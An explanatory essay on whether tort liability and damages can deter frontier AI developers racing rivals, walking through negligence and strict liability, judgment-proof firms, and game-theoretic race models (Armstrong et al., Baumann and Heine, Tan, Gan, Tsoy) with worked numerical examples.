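# Liability and the AI race: does the threat of damages deter a developer whose rivals would build anyway?

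## How liability is supposed to deter, and what a rival changes

Tort liability is the duty to pay damages to people one has wrongfully harmed, enforced through private lawsuits. A driver who hits a pedestrian, a doctor who botches an operation and a manufacturer whose product injures a buyer can all be sued. In the United States, judges have made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version. It already covers companies that build artificial intelligence, without a new statute, and the first large group of lawsuits over chatbots is now in the courts.

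Damages compensate victims, and they also deter, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. The usual account of deterrence leaves out rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier developers (companies training models at or near the highest capability yet reached) are competing for what may be an enormous prize, and executives at each can argue that if their company slows down, another will build the same thing. Scholars disagree about how much the threat of damages deters a company under those conditions.

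### What a victim has to prove

Most tort claims allege negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes reasonable care to people their activities foreseeably endanger. A developer that is careless in building, storing or releasing a model may therefore have to pay for the injuries and property damage that follow.

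Strict liability is harsher because the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. American courts apply it to a short list of activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. They generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, a condition that Shavell (2018) criticises in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI developers to escape strict liability more easily as dangerous models become common. If so, competition would weaken the legal case for strict liability by adding developers. Legislatures could override the courts, and Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model bill for doing so, which remains a proposal.

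Under either rule, the victim must show that the defendant's conduct was a but-for cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. Van der Merwe and his co-authors imagine a company that releases a powerful system without proper safeguards, after which a criminal uses it to write a destructive computer worm. If the criminal could not have written the worm without the system, the release is a but-for cause of the damage. In a negligence case over inadequate testing, the victim must also show that more testing would have prevented the harm, perhaps because the company would have held the model back. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax this burden when it would prevent a whole class of deserving plaintiffs from recovering damages.

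Strict liability and negligence also differ in which decisions they affect. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates the difference with driving. Drivers who must pay for every accident will drive carefully, and they will also stay home when a trip is worth less to them than the damages they can expect to owe pedestrians. Drivers who pay only when negligent have no such reason to stay home, because they owe nothing for accidents that happen despite their care.

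Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, applies the point to AI. If the driver of an SUV runs someone over, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or a smaller car would have done. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, expects courts to treat developers the same way, checking whether they used established safety techniques but not whether anyone should have built the system. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. There is precedent for this view in a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows to be too harmful for anyone to use. The disagreement matters a good deal for a race because rivals put the most pressure on a developer's decision to release now or wait.

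### An accident, a precaution and a prize

Expected liability is the damages a firm would have to pay multiplied by the probability of having to pay them. Suppose a company is about to release a system whose failure would do $50 billion of damage, and a court would make the company pay all of it. The chance of failure is now 4 percent, so expected liability is $2 billion. Further testing and repair would cost $500 million and reduce the chance to 1 percent, which would lower expected liability to $500 million. With no rivals to worry about, the company would do this work, because spending $500 million would reduce its expected liability by $1.5 billion.

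A competitor may also be racing the company for a winner-take-all prize, a reward that goes wholly or almost wholly to whoever finishes first. If the prize is worth $40 billion and the months of testing lower the company's chance of winning it by five percentage points, testing costs the company another $2 billion in expectation. The precaution then costs the company $2.5 billion in total and still saves it only $1.5 billion, so the company skips it.

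The company's liability has not changed, since it faces the same court, the same $50 billion and the same 4 percent, but it now has more to lose by being careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats this mechanism as familiar from earlier models of races. With these numbers, any prize above $20 billion is enough to make the company choose not to be careful. To reverse that choice, damages would have to exceed roughly $83 billion, far more than the harm itself.

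A negligence rule might do slightly better than strict liability here. A company that tested properly would owe nothing for the remaining 1 percent of risk, so testing could save it as much as $2 billion, which is still less than $2.5 billion. The $2 billion figure assumes courts would make a careless company pay for every accident, including those that testing would not have prevented.

The calculation is different for society. The five points of probability that the company gives up go to its rival, whose expected winnings rise by the same $2 billion, so the lost prize is largely a transfer between the two firms. Society loses the $500 million spent on testing, plus whatever the public loses by getting the product later, and avoids $1.5 billion in harm. The testing is therefore worth doing unless the delay costs the public more than $1 billion, and the company has skipped it largely to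 keep money from going to its rival. Ordinary damages don't address that motive, because courts base them on what the victim lost.

People often confuse how much good one firm's restraint does with whether the firm has an incentive to show it. In the example, the company no longer has an incentive to test, but testing would still benefit the public because a tested system is less likely to fail, whatever the rival does. Conversely, suppose the market has room for only one such system, and if the company abandons the project, its rival will release an equivalent one with the same 4 percent risk. Withdrawing would reduce the company's expected liability from $2 billion to zero, a strong private reason to withdraw, but would leave the public just as exposed. An executive who argues that restraint would achieve nothing may therefore be right about the public's exposure in some cases, but the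 argument has no bearing on whether the threat of damages can influence the company.

### Three claims about rivals

The company in the example skips testing even though it would have to pay for the accident in full. Critics of liability often go further and say that the presence of a rival reduces what the company would have to pay. They have three different claims in mind, each of which needs its own evidence.

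One argument is that a rival's presence removes the developer's legal responsibility. On this view, if another firm would have released an equivalent model a month later, the harm would have happened anyway, so the developer is not a but-for cause of it. If courts accepted this, testing would save the developer nothing instead of $1.5 billion. However, the but-for test concerns a particular injury to a particular person. The developer would have to show that the rival's model would have injured the same victim, which is much harder than showing that the industry would have carried on. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil contrasts AI with climate change. Nobody can trace a flood to one driver's exhaust, but a person harmed by an AI system can usually identify the system. That may be too optimistic for a stolen password or a cyberattack, where the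 victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

Another claim is that rivals reduce the damages each firm expects to pay. This can happen when several firms contribute to one harm, and the size of the reduction depends on state law. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, who may then seek contributions from the others. (When no one could identify which maker's product caused the harm, courts have occasionally divided damages by sales among makers of an identical product, a rule called market-share liability.) If two firms split the bill equally in the earlier example of the $50 billion accident, without any prize, testing saves the company $750 million, and it still tests. With four firms the saving is $375 million, less than the testing costs, and the company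 stops. But a firm whose system causes an accident by itself owes the whole amount, however many rivals it has.

The remaining claim is that liability moves dangerous work to firms that cannot pay the damages a court would award. Lawyers call such defendants judgment-proof. Shavell set out the economics in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) and pointed out that companies, as well as individuals, can be judgment-proof. A judgment-proof firm ignores the part of the harm it could not pay for. If the firm in the example had only $5 billion in assets and no insurance, testing would protect just $150 million of its own money, so it would not test even without a race.

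Large developers face the same problem once the possible harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A better safety programme would cost $40 million more than a basic one and cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. That would reduce the expected harm to the public by $1 billion. Under strict liability, it would save the developer only $25 million in expected damages, because the developer can't pay out more than its assets, so it stays with the basic programme. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better in this situation, because extra care raises the chance that a jury will clear the developer of liability altogether. Insurance would cover only part of the shortfall, since policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, according to Weil's interview with AXRP.

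A similar problem arises between countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that liability regimes confined to one territory are increasingly inadequate for AI when countries behave more like competitors in an arms race than like partners. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil responds that the worry about losing to China applies to any domestic rule on AI, and to liability less than most, since liability leaves companies free to pursue whatever does more good than harm. That seems a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't show that AI development would stay in the country that imposes liability.

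### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Competition played a small part in the best-known exchange about tort law and frontier AI, which took place in 2024. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave tort law a subsidiary role, filling the gap until governments regulate and supporting regulation afterwards. If forced to choose, they would take regulation, because causation may be hard to prove, legal doctrine develops slowly, and no company can pay more in damages than it has.

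Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, who know more about their systems than regulators do. For catastrophes too large to compensate, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages, sums beyond the victim's own loss, in cases that came close to disaster. For example, if an AI system harms 100 people in a drug trial, and a jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer would pay an extra $2 billion, or $20 million per victim. Weil concedes that current doctrine is an obstacle because it requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages.

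Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggest that one company's irresponsible practices might have "a contagion effect", weakening other companies' incentives to act responsibly. They also note that deterrence depends on what a company believes about its own risks, so the companies that release most eagerly may be those that have most underestimated the danger. These two problems could compound each other, with the most optimistic company setting the pace for everyone.

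Weil lists arms-race dynamics among the problems that liability may not fully capture, and suggests international coordination and antitrust exemptions that would let competitors lawfully agree to slow down. In one example, Meta releases Llama 4 with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. Chinese developers learn from it and draw closer to the frontier, OpenAI responds to the pressure by taking less care, and an OpenAI system then hurts someone. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable, because tort law requires a reasonably close and foreseeable connection between conduct and injury, and this chain is too long. The pressure that one developer puts on another is therefore a harmful side effect for which nobody pays damages.

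In a later article, Weil replies to critics who fear that liability would stifle innovation. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, Weil argues, companies will have strong reasons to invest even after bearing its full risks. Weil is probably right that they would still build. But a larger prize also means they lose more with each month of delay, and Weil's punitive damages rise with the risk a developer creates, not with the size of the prize. The damages could still outweigh the prize where the possible catastrophe is very large, but they would not be designed to do so.

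Ramakrishnan has since moved further from Weil. In a September 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI. The 2026 article withdraws that view, arguing that highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging, and calls for regulation before harm occurs. It also describes several complaints against OpenAI, which allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day, squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In one of these cases, OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. If a jury believes the plaintiffs, Google's launch date will be evidence of OpenAI's negligence and will not excuse it.

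Ramakrishnan also argues that damages may not deter a developer that has already caused a harm too large to pay for, because it has little left to lose from causing a second one. While the first case is in court, the developer's best hope of survival may be to race even faster and earn enough to pay the damages. Ramakrishnan offers no example of an AI company doing this, and the argument assumes a firm already in serious financial trouble, but for such a firm the prospect of a large judgment would be a reason to take more risk.

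## Theory: what liability does in models of a race

A company that skips a worthwhile safety test because it fears losing a prize may be choosing sensibly given what its rival is doing, and the rival is in the same position. Economists analyse such situations with game theory, looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. Several researchers have modelled technology races this way, and some have included liability. Their results depend heavily on who is harmed when something goes wrong and on what a competitor expects to happen if it holds back.

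### A race without courts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of an AI race that later authors have built on. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster, which leaves every team with nothing.

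A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and its worth to the losers depends on what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium these effects balance, and each team's safety level equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and lowers it to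 60 percent with five.

The race is more dangerous when the teams know their capabilities. If both teams in the two-team race learn their own capabilities before choosing how safe to be, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk. The risk is also 67 percent if they learn each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival then cuts safety to stay ahead.

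Armstrong and colleagues' model has no courts, but a simple liability rule is easy to add. Suppose two teams race with full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, and the winner must pay damages worth half the prize if its AI causes a disaster. Both teams then choose a safety level of about 0.83 instead of 0.5. If the damages are worth the whole prize, both choose complete safety. Damages make the teams more cautious because only the winner pays them, whereas the disaster hurts everyone. The calculation assumes that the winner can still pay after the disaster has destroyed its prize.

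### Damages above the harm

*Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* (Baumann and Heine, 2013) examines liability in a more ordinary race, in which several firms compete to invent a product. The first to succeed gets a monopoly, and the others get nothing. Each firm chooses how fast to work. Working faster costs more and leaves less time to find defects, so the product is more likely to hurt the people who buy it. When one firm speeds up, the others have a reason to speed up too.

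With damages equal to the harm, a lone firm launches at the right time. Competing firms launch too early, because each counts the profit it takes from its rivals as a gain, although society gains nothing from the transfer. To correct this, Baumann and Heine multiply the damages by a factor that makes haste more expensive:

Damages multiple = 1 + (number of rivals ÷ sensitivity) × (expected profit ÷ expected harm)

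Sensitivity is the percentage rise in the probability of an accident when a firm works 1 percent faster. Expected profit is what each firm expects, at the outset, to earn from the race after development costs, allowing for the chance of losing. Expected harm is the probability that the finished product causes an accident multiplied by the damage the accident would do. All three are measured at the speed that would be best for society.

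If three firms each expect a profit of $10 billion from a product with an expected harm of $2 billion, and the sensitivity is 1, courts should award 11 times the harm. The multiple is 1 + 2 × 5 because each firm has two rivals and expects a profit five times the expected harm. If the sensitivity were 2, meaning that haste was more dangerous, the multiple would fall to 6, because each dollar of damages would slow the firms more. A firm with no rivals should pay exactly the harm. Baumann and Heine prove that the multiple rises with the number of competitors, even after allowing for the effect of extra competitors on the other terms.

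Unlike the punitive damages that Weil proposes, the extra damages that Baumann and Heine propose rise with the profit at stake and the number of rivals, which drive the race. But to set them, a court would have to estimate what every firm in the industry expected to earn and how much safer a later launch would have been. Baumann and Heine accept that a jury could not set the multiple by its own sense of fairness. They also suggest paying the extra damages to the public, so that victims and their lawyers have no extra reason to sue.

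The victims in this model are customers who foresee the average danger and pay accordingly. A product is worth more to buyers if they can collect 11 times their losses, so the firm recovers the expected extra damages through a higher price. It keeps its profit on average but loses money if it is hastier than buyers expected. Bystanders, who may suffer much of the harm from an AI disaster, pay the developer nothing, so it can't recover damages owed to them in the same way. Those damages would reduce the prize as well as penalise haste, so a smaller multiple should be enough.

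Baumann and Heine also leave out the knowledge that other firms gain from an invention, which would be a reason for lower damages. They show that the multiple needed is smaller when a regulator screens products before sale.

### When the catastrophe falls on everyone

The competitors in Baumann and Heine's race face no danger from each other's products. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) instead assumes that a failure by either competitor is a catastrophe for both. Tan models two states, with the United States and China chiefly in mind, but also draws lessons for private developers.

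Each player has to decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system or let the other do it. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system works and is worth V, of which the loser receives a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. Both payoffs include the expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so that term cancels and the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision. The player moves first when V exceeds I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π].

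Suppose deployment costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.8, failure is a catastrophe in which each player loses 100, and the loser of the race gets nothing. A player then moves first once the system is worth more than 12.5. The player breaks even only at 37.5, where expected winnings of 30 cover the deployment cost of 10 and the player's own expected loss of 20. The socially optimal threshold is 62.5, because it counts both players' losses. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", because a player there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

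For example, if the system is worth 30, the leader's expected payoff is 24 − 20 − 10, a loss of 6. The follower expects to lose 20, so leading is better by 14. If the catastrophe were twice as costly, the leader would expect to lose 26 and the follower 40, and leading would still be better by 14. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe does not deter the race and widens the range in which players deploy at a loss. On this reasoning, even a limited AI disaster that convinced everyone of the danger would not slow the race unless it also led governments to change the payoffs.

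Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not strike first survives, at least for the time being, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In the AI race, as Tan describes it, waiting does not provide this safety.

### Making the leader pay, or sharing the prize

Liability gets around the cancellation because the follower does not owe it. If the leader must pay damages when a catastrophe occurs, its expected payoff falls by (1 − π) times the damages and the follower's stays the same. Raising the loser's share works from the other side, by making it less attractive to win. With the numbers above, the two remedies have these effects:

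| Damages owed by the leader | Loser's share of the prize | Value at which a player deploys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 62.5 |

Damages have to reach 200, or twice D, to bring deployment up to the social optimum. The leader's own loss of 100 does not deter it, because it would lose the same amount if it were the follower, so the damages have to cover both players' losses. Tan's social optimum counts only the two players. If two companies were racing, most of the harm would probably fall on outsiders, and the damages would have to cover that too. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and treats the result as a reason to make liability as large as practical.

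The result also depends on the leader paying alone. If an industry pool split the 200 equally between leader and follower, the damages would cancel out, as the catastrophe does, and the threshold would fall back to 12.5.

Tan's text and equations differ on when the leader pays. In the text, the leader hands money to an independent custodian before deploying, and forfeits it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe follows. In the equations, it loses the money only if there is a catastrophe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 40, instead of the 200 that Tan derives, would raise the threshold to 62.5. With a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the deposit could be a hundredth of the equivalent damages, which makes it much easier for a company to afford.

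However, a penalty for skipping certification resembles a licensing rule rather than tort liability, since the company owes it even if nobody is hurt. It works only if the certifier can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. The equations better describe tort law, which makes a defendant pay after the harm, so they apply only to catastrophes after which a court can still award damages and the defendant can still pay them.

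Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Developers would promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits from AI. In Tan's model, the optimal share depends on the danger. If the loser gets half, neither player ever wants to pay for deployment, however valuable the system is. Tan would still rather set the share too high than too low, arguing that the benefits lost through delay are finite and recoverable, while a catastrophe may not be.

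O'Keefe's clause, however, gives the money to good causes, not to the losing rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) accounts for this by adding such a clause to the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors. Firms in this version may like the donations less than keeping the money, but they all get the same satisfaction from the donations whoever wins. Winning therefore matters less, and the firms behave as if there were less enmity between them.

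Suppose the firms know who is ahead, the leader would run a 50 percent risk of disaster without a pledge, and the firms value a donated prize at 60 percent of one they keep. A pledge to donate 62.5 percent of the profits would then remove the risk. It would also raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, because a certain prize, even with most of it given away, is worth more to the leader than an even chance of keeping the whole prize. Bova and colleagues find that firms are generally more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous.

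Their clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so a single holdout can block it. They also acknowledge that the winner of such a race might become powerful enough to obstruct legal proceedings and break its promise. A court trying to collect damages from that company would have the same problem.

### Would the rival deploy anyway?

The risk of catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system instead. A player therefore faces the same 20 percent chance of catastrophe whether or not it deploys. This assumption formalizes the argument that rivals would build anyway, so the model shows what follows if the argument is true but gives no reason to believe it.

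Relaxing the assumption changes the result a good deal. If a player thinks its rival has only an even chance of deploying, it loses 10 in expectation by holding back, instead of 20. The threshold for moving first then rises from 12.5 to 25, as much as damages of 50 would achieve. At a value of 30, a player treating this as a single decision would deploy only if it put the chance of its rival deploying above 30 percent. If each were confident that the other would wait, neither would deploy, because deploying would bring an expected loss of 6 and waiting would bring no loss. Mutual restraint is then also an equilibrium, but a lack of trust prevents the players from reaching it.

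A 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon supports the same conclusion. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint is stable when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes players who have not yet started racing, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default. This objection has some merit. If both players expect the system's value to climb past 37.5, each knows that the other will eventually want to deploy, and each would rather go slightly earlier than be beaten, so restraint can break down. Whether a particular rival is that close and that determined is a factual question, and the answer will differ between two American companies, or between an American company and a Chinese one.

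The threshold for moving first also depends on the assumption that both systems are equally dangerous. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of working safely and its rival's only 70 percent. Without liability, its threshold falls from 12.5 to zero, so it would deploy a system of no value to itself just to keep the rival's off the market. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and attributes this kind of reasoning to the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. To keep the threshold with liability at 62.5, damages would have to rise from 200 to 250. If the player instead thought its rival's system was safer, with a 90 percent chance of success, the threshold would be 25 even without liability.

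So the shared catastrophe stops affecting a company's decision to deploy only if its rival is certain to deploy and exactly as dangerous. All the pressure to move first then comes from the prize, whereas in Gan's model it comes partly from the shared hazard. Tan's thresholds also compare the players at a single moment, with the chance of success fixed. They show how liability could delay a deployment, which would leave more time for safety research, but not how much testing a company would choose to do.

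### Competition without a race

Economists have long had a more reassuring view of most competition, which is not a race for a single prize. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews research, beginning with Shavell's 1987 book on accident law, that found surprisingly little interaction between market structure and liability. The economists Daughety and Reinganum, whom Trout quotes, conclude from this that governments can set competition policy without regard to product liability rules.

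If a power tool manufacturer has to pay for the injuries its tools cause, and a $3 guard would prevent $5 of expected injuries per tool, it saves $2 on every tool by fitting the guard. Competition affects the price and how many tools each firm sells, but not whether the guard is worth fitting. Where buyers can see the danger, the firm has a further reason to fit the guard, because they will pay less for a tool without one.

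The result fails when safety requires a large investment before any sales. Suppose a $300 million research programme would cut expected damages by $5 per unit. A firm selling 100 million units would save $500 million and pay for the research. If four firms shared that market equally, each would save only $125 million, and none would pay for the research alone. The incentive is weaker still if rivals can copy the findings, since each firm can wait for another to do the work.

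Trout describes other exceptions. When buyers can't tell how safe a product is, the market does less to reward care. When early investment brings a lasting advantage, firms may invest in securing the lead at the expense of safety. Trout also discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which firms in financial trouble take too little care if they mainly fear low profits, but may take too much if they mainly fear a ruinous lawsuit.

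Trout finds several of these conditions in frontier AI, including expensive research that benefits competitors and a race for market share. The separability result is therefore a poor guide to whether developers will fund safety research or delay a launch. It may hold better for precautions that cost money each time they are used, such as a filter that checks each request to a chatbot, because the saving on each request doesn't depend on how many rivals the developer has.

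Insurance would not by itself correct the advantage of going first. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, points out that a premium matching the true risk replaces expected damages, so the developer faces the same trade-off as before. Insurers could still help by funding safety research or enforcing their own safety codes. They have less reason than developers to sacrifice safety for speed, because it makes no difference to them which of their customers wins.

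### Passing liability down the supply chain

Frontier developers also sell other businesses access to their models, and the prices they charge can change who ends up bearing the cost of liability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that supplies several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much to spend to make its model safer. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies decide how much further safety training to pay for and how much to sell.

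In the basic version, only the agencies pay for accidents. Competition makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The developer may spend too little, since its research helps every agency but it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. But more competition also reduces the agencies' profits, which can lower total spending on safety.

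Tsoy then asks what happens if the developer is also liable. Suppose accidents cost an agency $1 per booking, and a change in the law moves 60 cents of that to the developer. The developer raises its fee by 60 cents, the agency pays the same total as before, and neither has a reason to spend more on safety.

Liability for harm that neither party previously paid for has two opposing effects. Both parties have more to gain from preventing accidents, which encourages them to invest more in safety. But some accidents will happen however much they invest, and the cost of those accidents works like a tax. It reduces sales and profits, which lowers the return on safety spending. Tsoy finds that the new liability increases safety investment when safety work can prevent most of the accidents, and may reduce it otherwise.

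The result for shifted liability requires the developer and its customers to bargain over safety spending as well as fees. That is plausible for a large corporate contract and less so for a small business that accepts standard terms. The result also requires customers who can pay damages. If a customer would go bankrupt after a serious accident, moving the liability to a solvent developer changes more than the fee, because the developer pays damages that would otherwise go unpaid. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business, so the findings apply to routine errors in settled markets. They don't show that a developer could pass on the cost of a catastrophe, particularly one that happened before it had customers.

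## Theory: how much of the racing comes from the prize and how much from shared risk

A developer in a race goes too fast because it wants the prize and because it neglects part of the harm that its speed does to others. Liability can correct the neglect but doesn't remove the desire for the prize, so how much racing a liability rule could stop depends on how strong each motive is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives rough estimates of both.

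### The value of a month

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, safety research and capability research, which produces stronger models. At full speed, half the compute goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety, and the period lasts 18 months. Because compute doubles every six months, halving the capability share adds only about four months.

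Each month carries some risk of a catastrophe that wipes out all three companies. Part of this hazard comes from using a powerful model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. If the companies slow down, they spend longer with each dangerous model but know more by the time they build the next. In the baseline, the extra knowledge reduces the total hazard by more than the extra time adds to it. Gan's "value of a month" is the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. At full speed it is 8.3 percent, enough to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent if all three companies took the extra month.

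If a single rule set the pace for all three companies, one of them would still win the prize. The only cost of another month of delay would be getting the money later, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent. The companies would keep slowing down until another month of delay was worth no more than that.

A company that delays alone also falls behind its rivals. Its lower odds of winning reduce its expected payoff by a further 2.5 percent, bringing the total reduction from a month's delay to 2.75 percent. The delay removes only the danger from the company's own models, which is a third of the industry's total. The company will therefore wait only if the value of a month's delay by the whole industry is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

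### Removing one motive at a time

To separate the two motives, Gan removes each in turn. In one version of the model, a lottery awards the prize, so speed no longer helps. In another, speed still helps, but each company takes into account all the danger its research creates, including its rivals' losses.

| | Value of a month needed to justify waiting | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
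|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts its rivals' losses | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A lottery awards the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize first achieves 91 percent of that reduction, while removing the neglected hazard first achieves 61 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because each motive strengthens the other, and whichever is removed first is credited with that interaction. The contest raises the value needed to justify waiting by 2.5 percentage points for a company that counts all the danger, and by 7.5 for one that counts a third of it. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

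The contest accounts for less of the gap if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, and removing the neglected hazard first closes 80 percent.

This happens because Gan has no direct measure of the contest's strength. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then sets the contest just strong enough to produce that share. When the risk is lower, companies have less reason to hold back, so a weaker contest produces the same share. Below a risk of about 12 percent, impatience and neglected hazard would push companies past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be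 higher than these general estimates.

The other inputs are also illustrative. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than estimates. The finding that the motives reinforce each other seems more reliable than any of the percentages.

### How large the damages would have to be

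When each company in the model counts its rivals' losses, the effect resembles a liability rule that makes a developer compensate its competitors. This would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent, but much of the racing would remain. Tort law, however, would mostly compensate the public, whose losses Gan leaves out. The common rule maximises the companies' combined payoff, so 69 months is not necessarily the best pace for society. People outside the industry might want a slower pace because they would also suffer in a catastrophe, or a faster one because they would benefit from the technology. Liability could also achieve more than 61 percent.

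Adding damages to Gan's equations shows roughly how large they would have to be. A company's stake here means the amount it expects to be worth at the end, including its chance of the prize. Compensating two rivals would cost about twice the stake. Damages alone would slow a company to the pace of the common rule only if they were roughly 32 times the stake, or six times in the lower-risk case. The public's losses in a global catastrophe could easily be that large, so full liability could in principle outweigh the prize's incentive to race.

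No company can pay 32 times what it is worth, and in this model the catastrophe leaves the developer with nothing. The money would have to come from insurers, or from a deposit paid beforehand like the one Tan proposes. On these numbers, the prize weakens liability mainly by raising the necessary damages far beyond what a developer could pay.

### When only one company slows down

Liability might restrain only one developer, perhaps because only one has much to lose in court. Gan finds that if one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. The public is safer even though the rivals still build, because in this model each company's systems are a separate source of danger. According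 to Gan, a pledge by all three to keep to the slower pace would fail, since each would gain by breaking it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, reports that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, whether competitors slow down depends on the size of the prize. When one of three companies slows slightly, the others follow if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of each company's value, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline the prize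 is worth exactly three times as much, so the others don't respond to a small slowdown.

Both models imply that a race is more dangerous when more firms take part. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with more firms, the industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. Past a critical number, firms race even though they expect a net loss from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. Tan's players deploy at a loss for the same reason. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.
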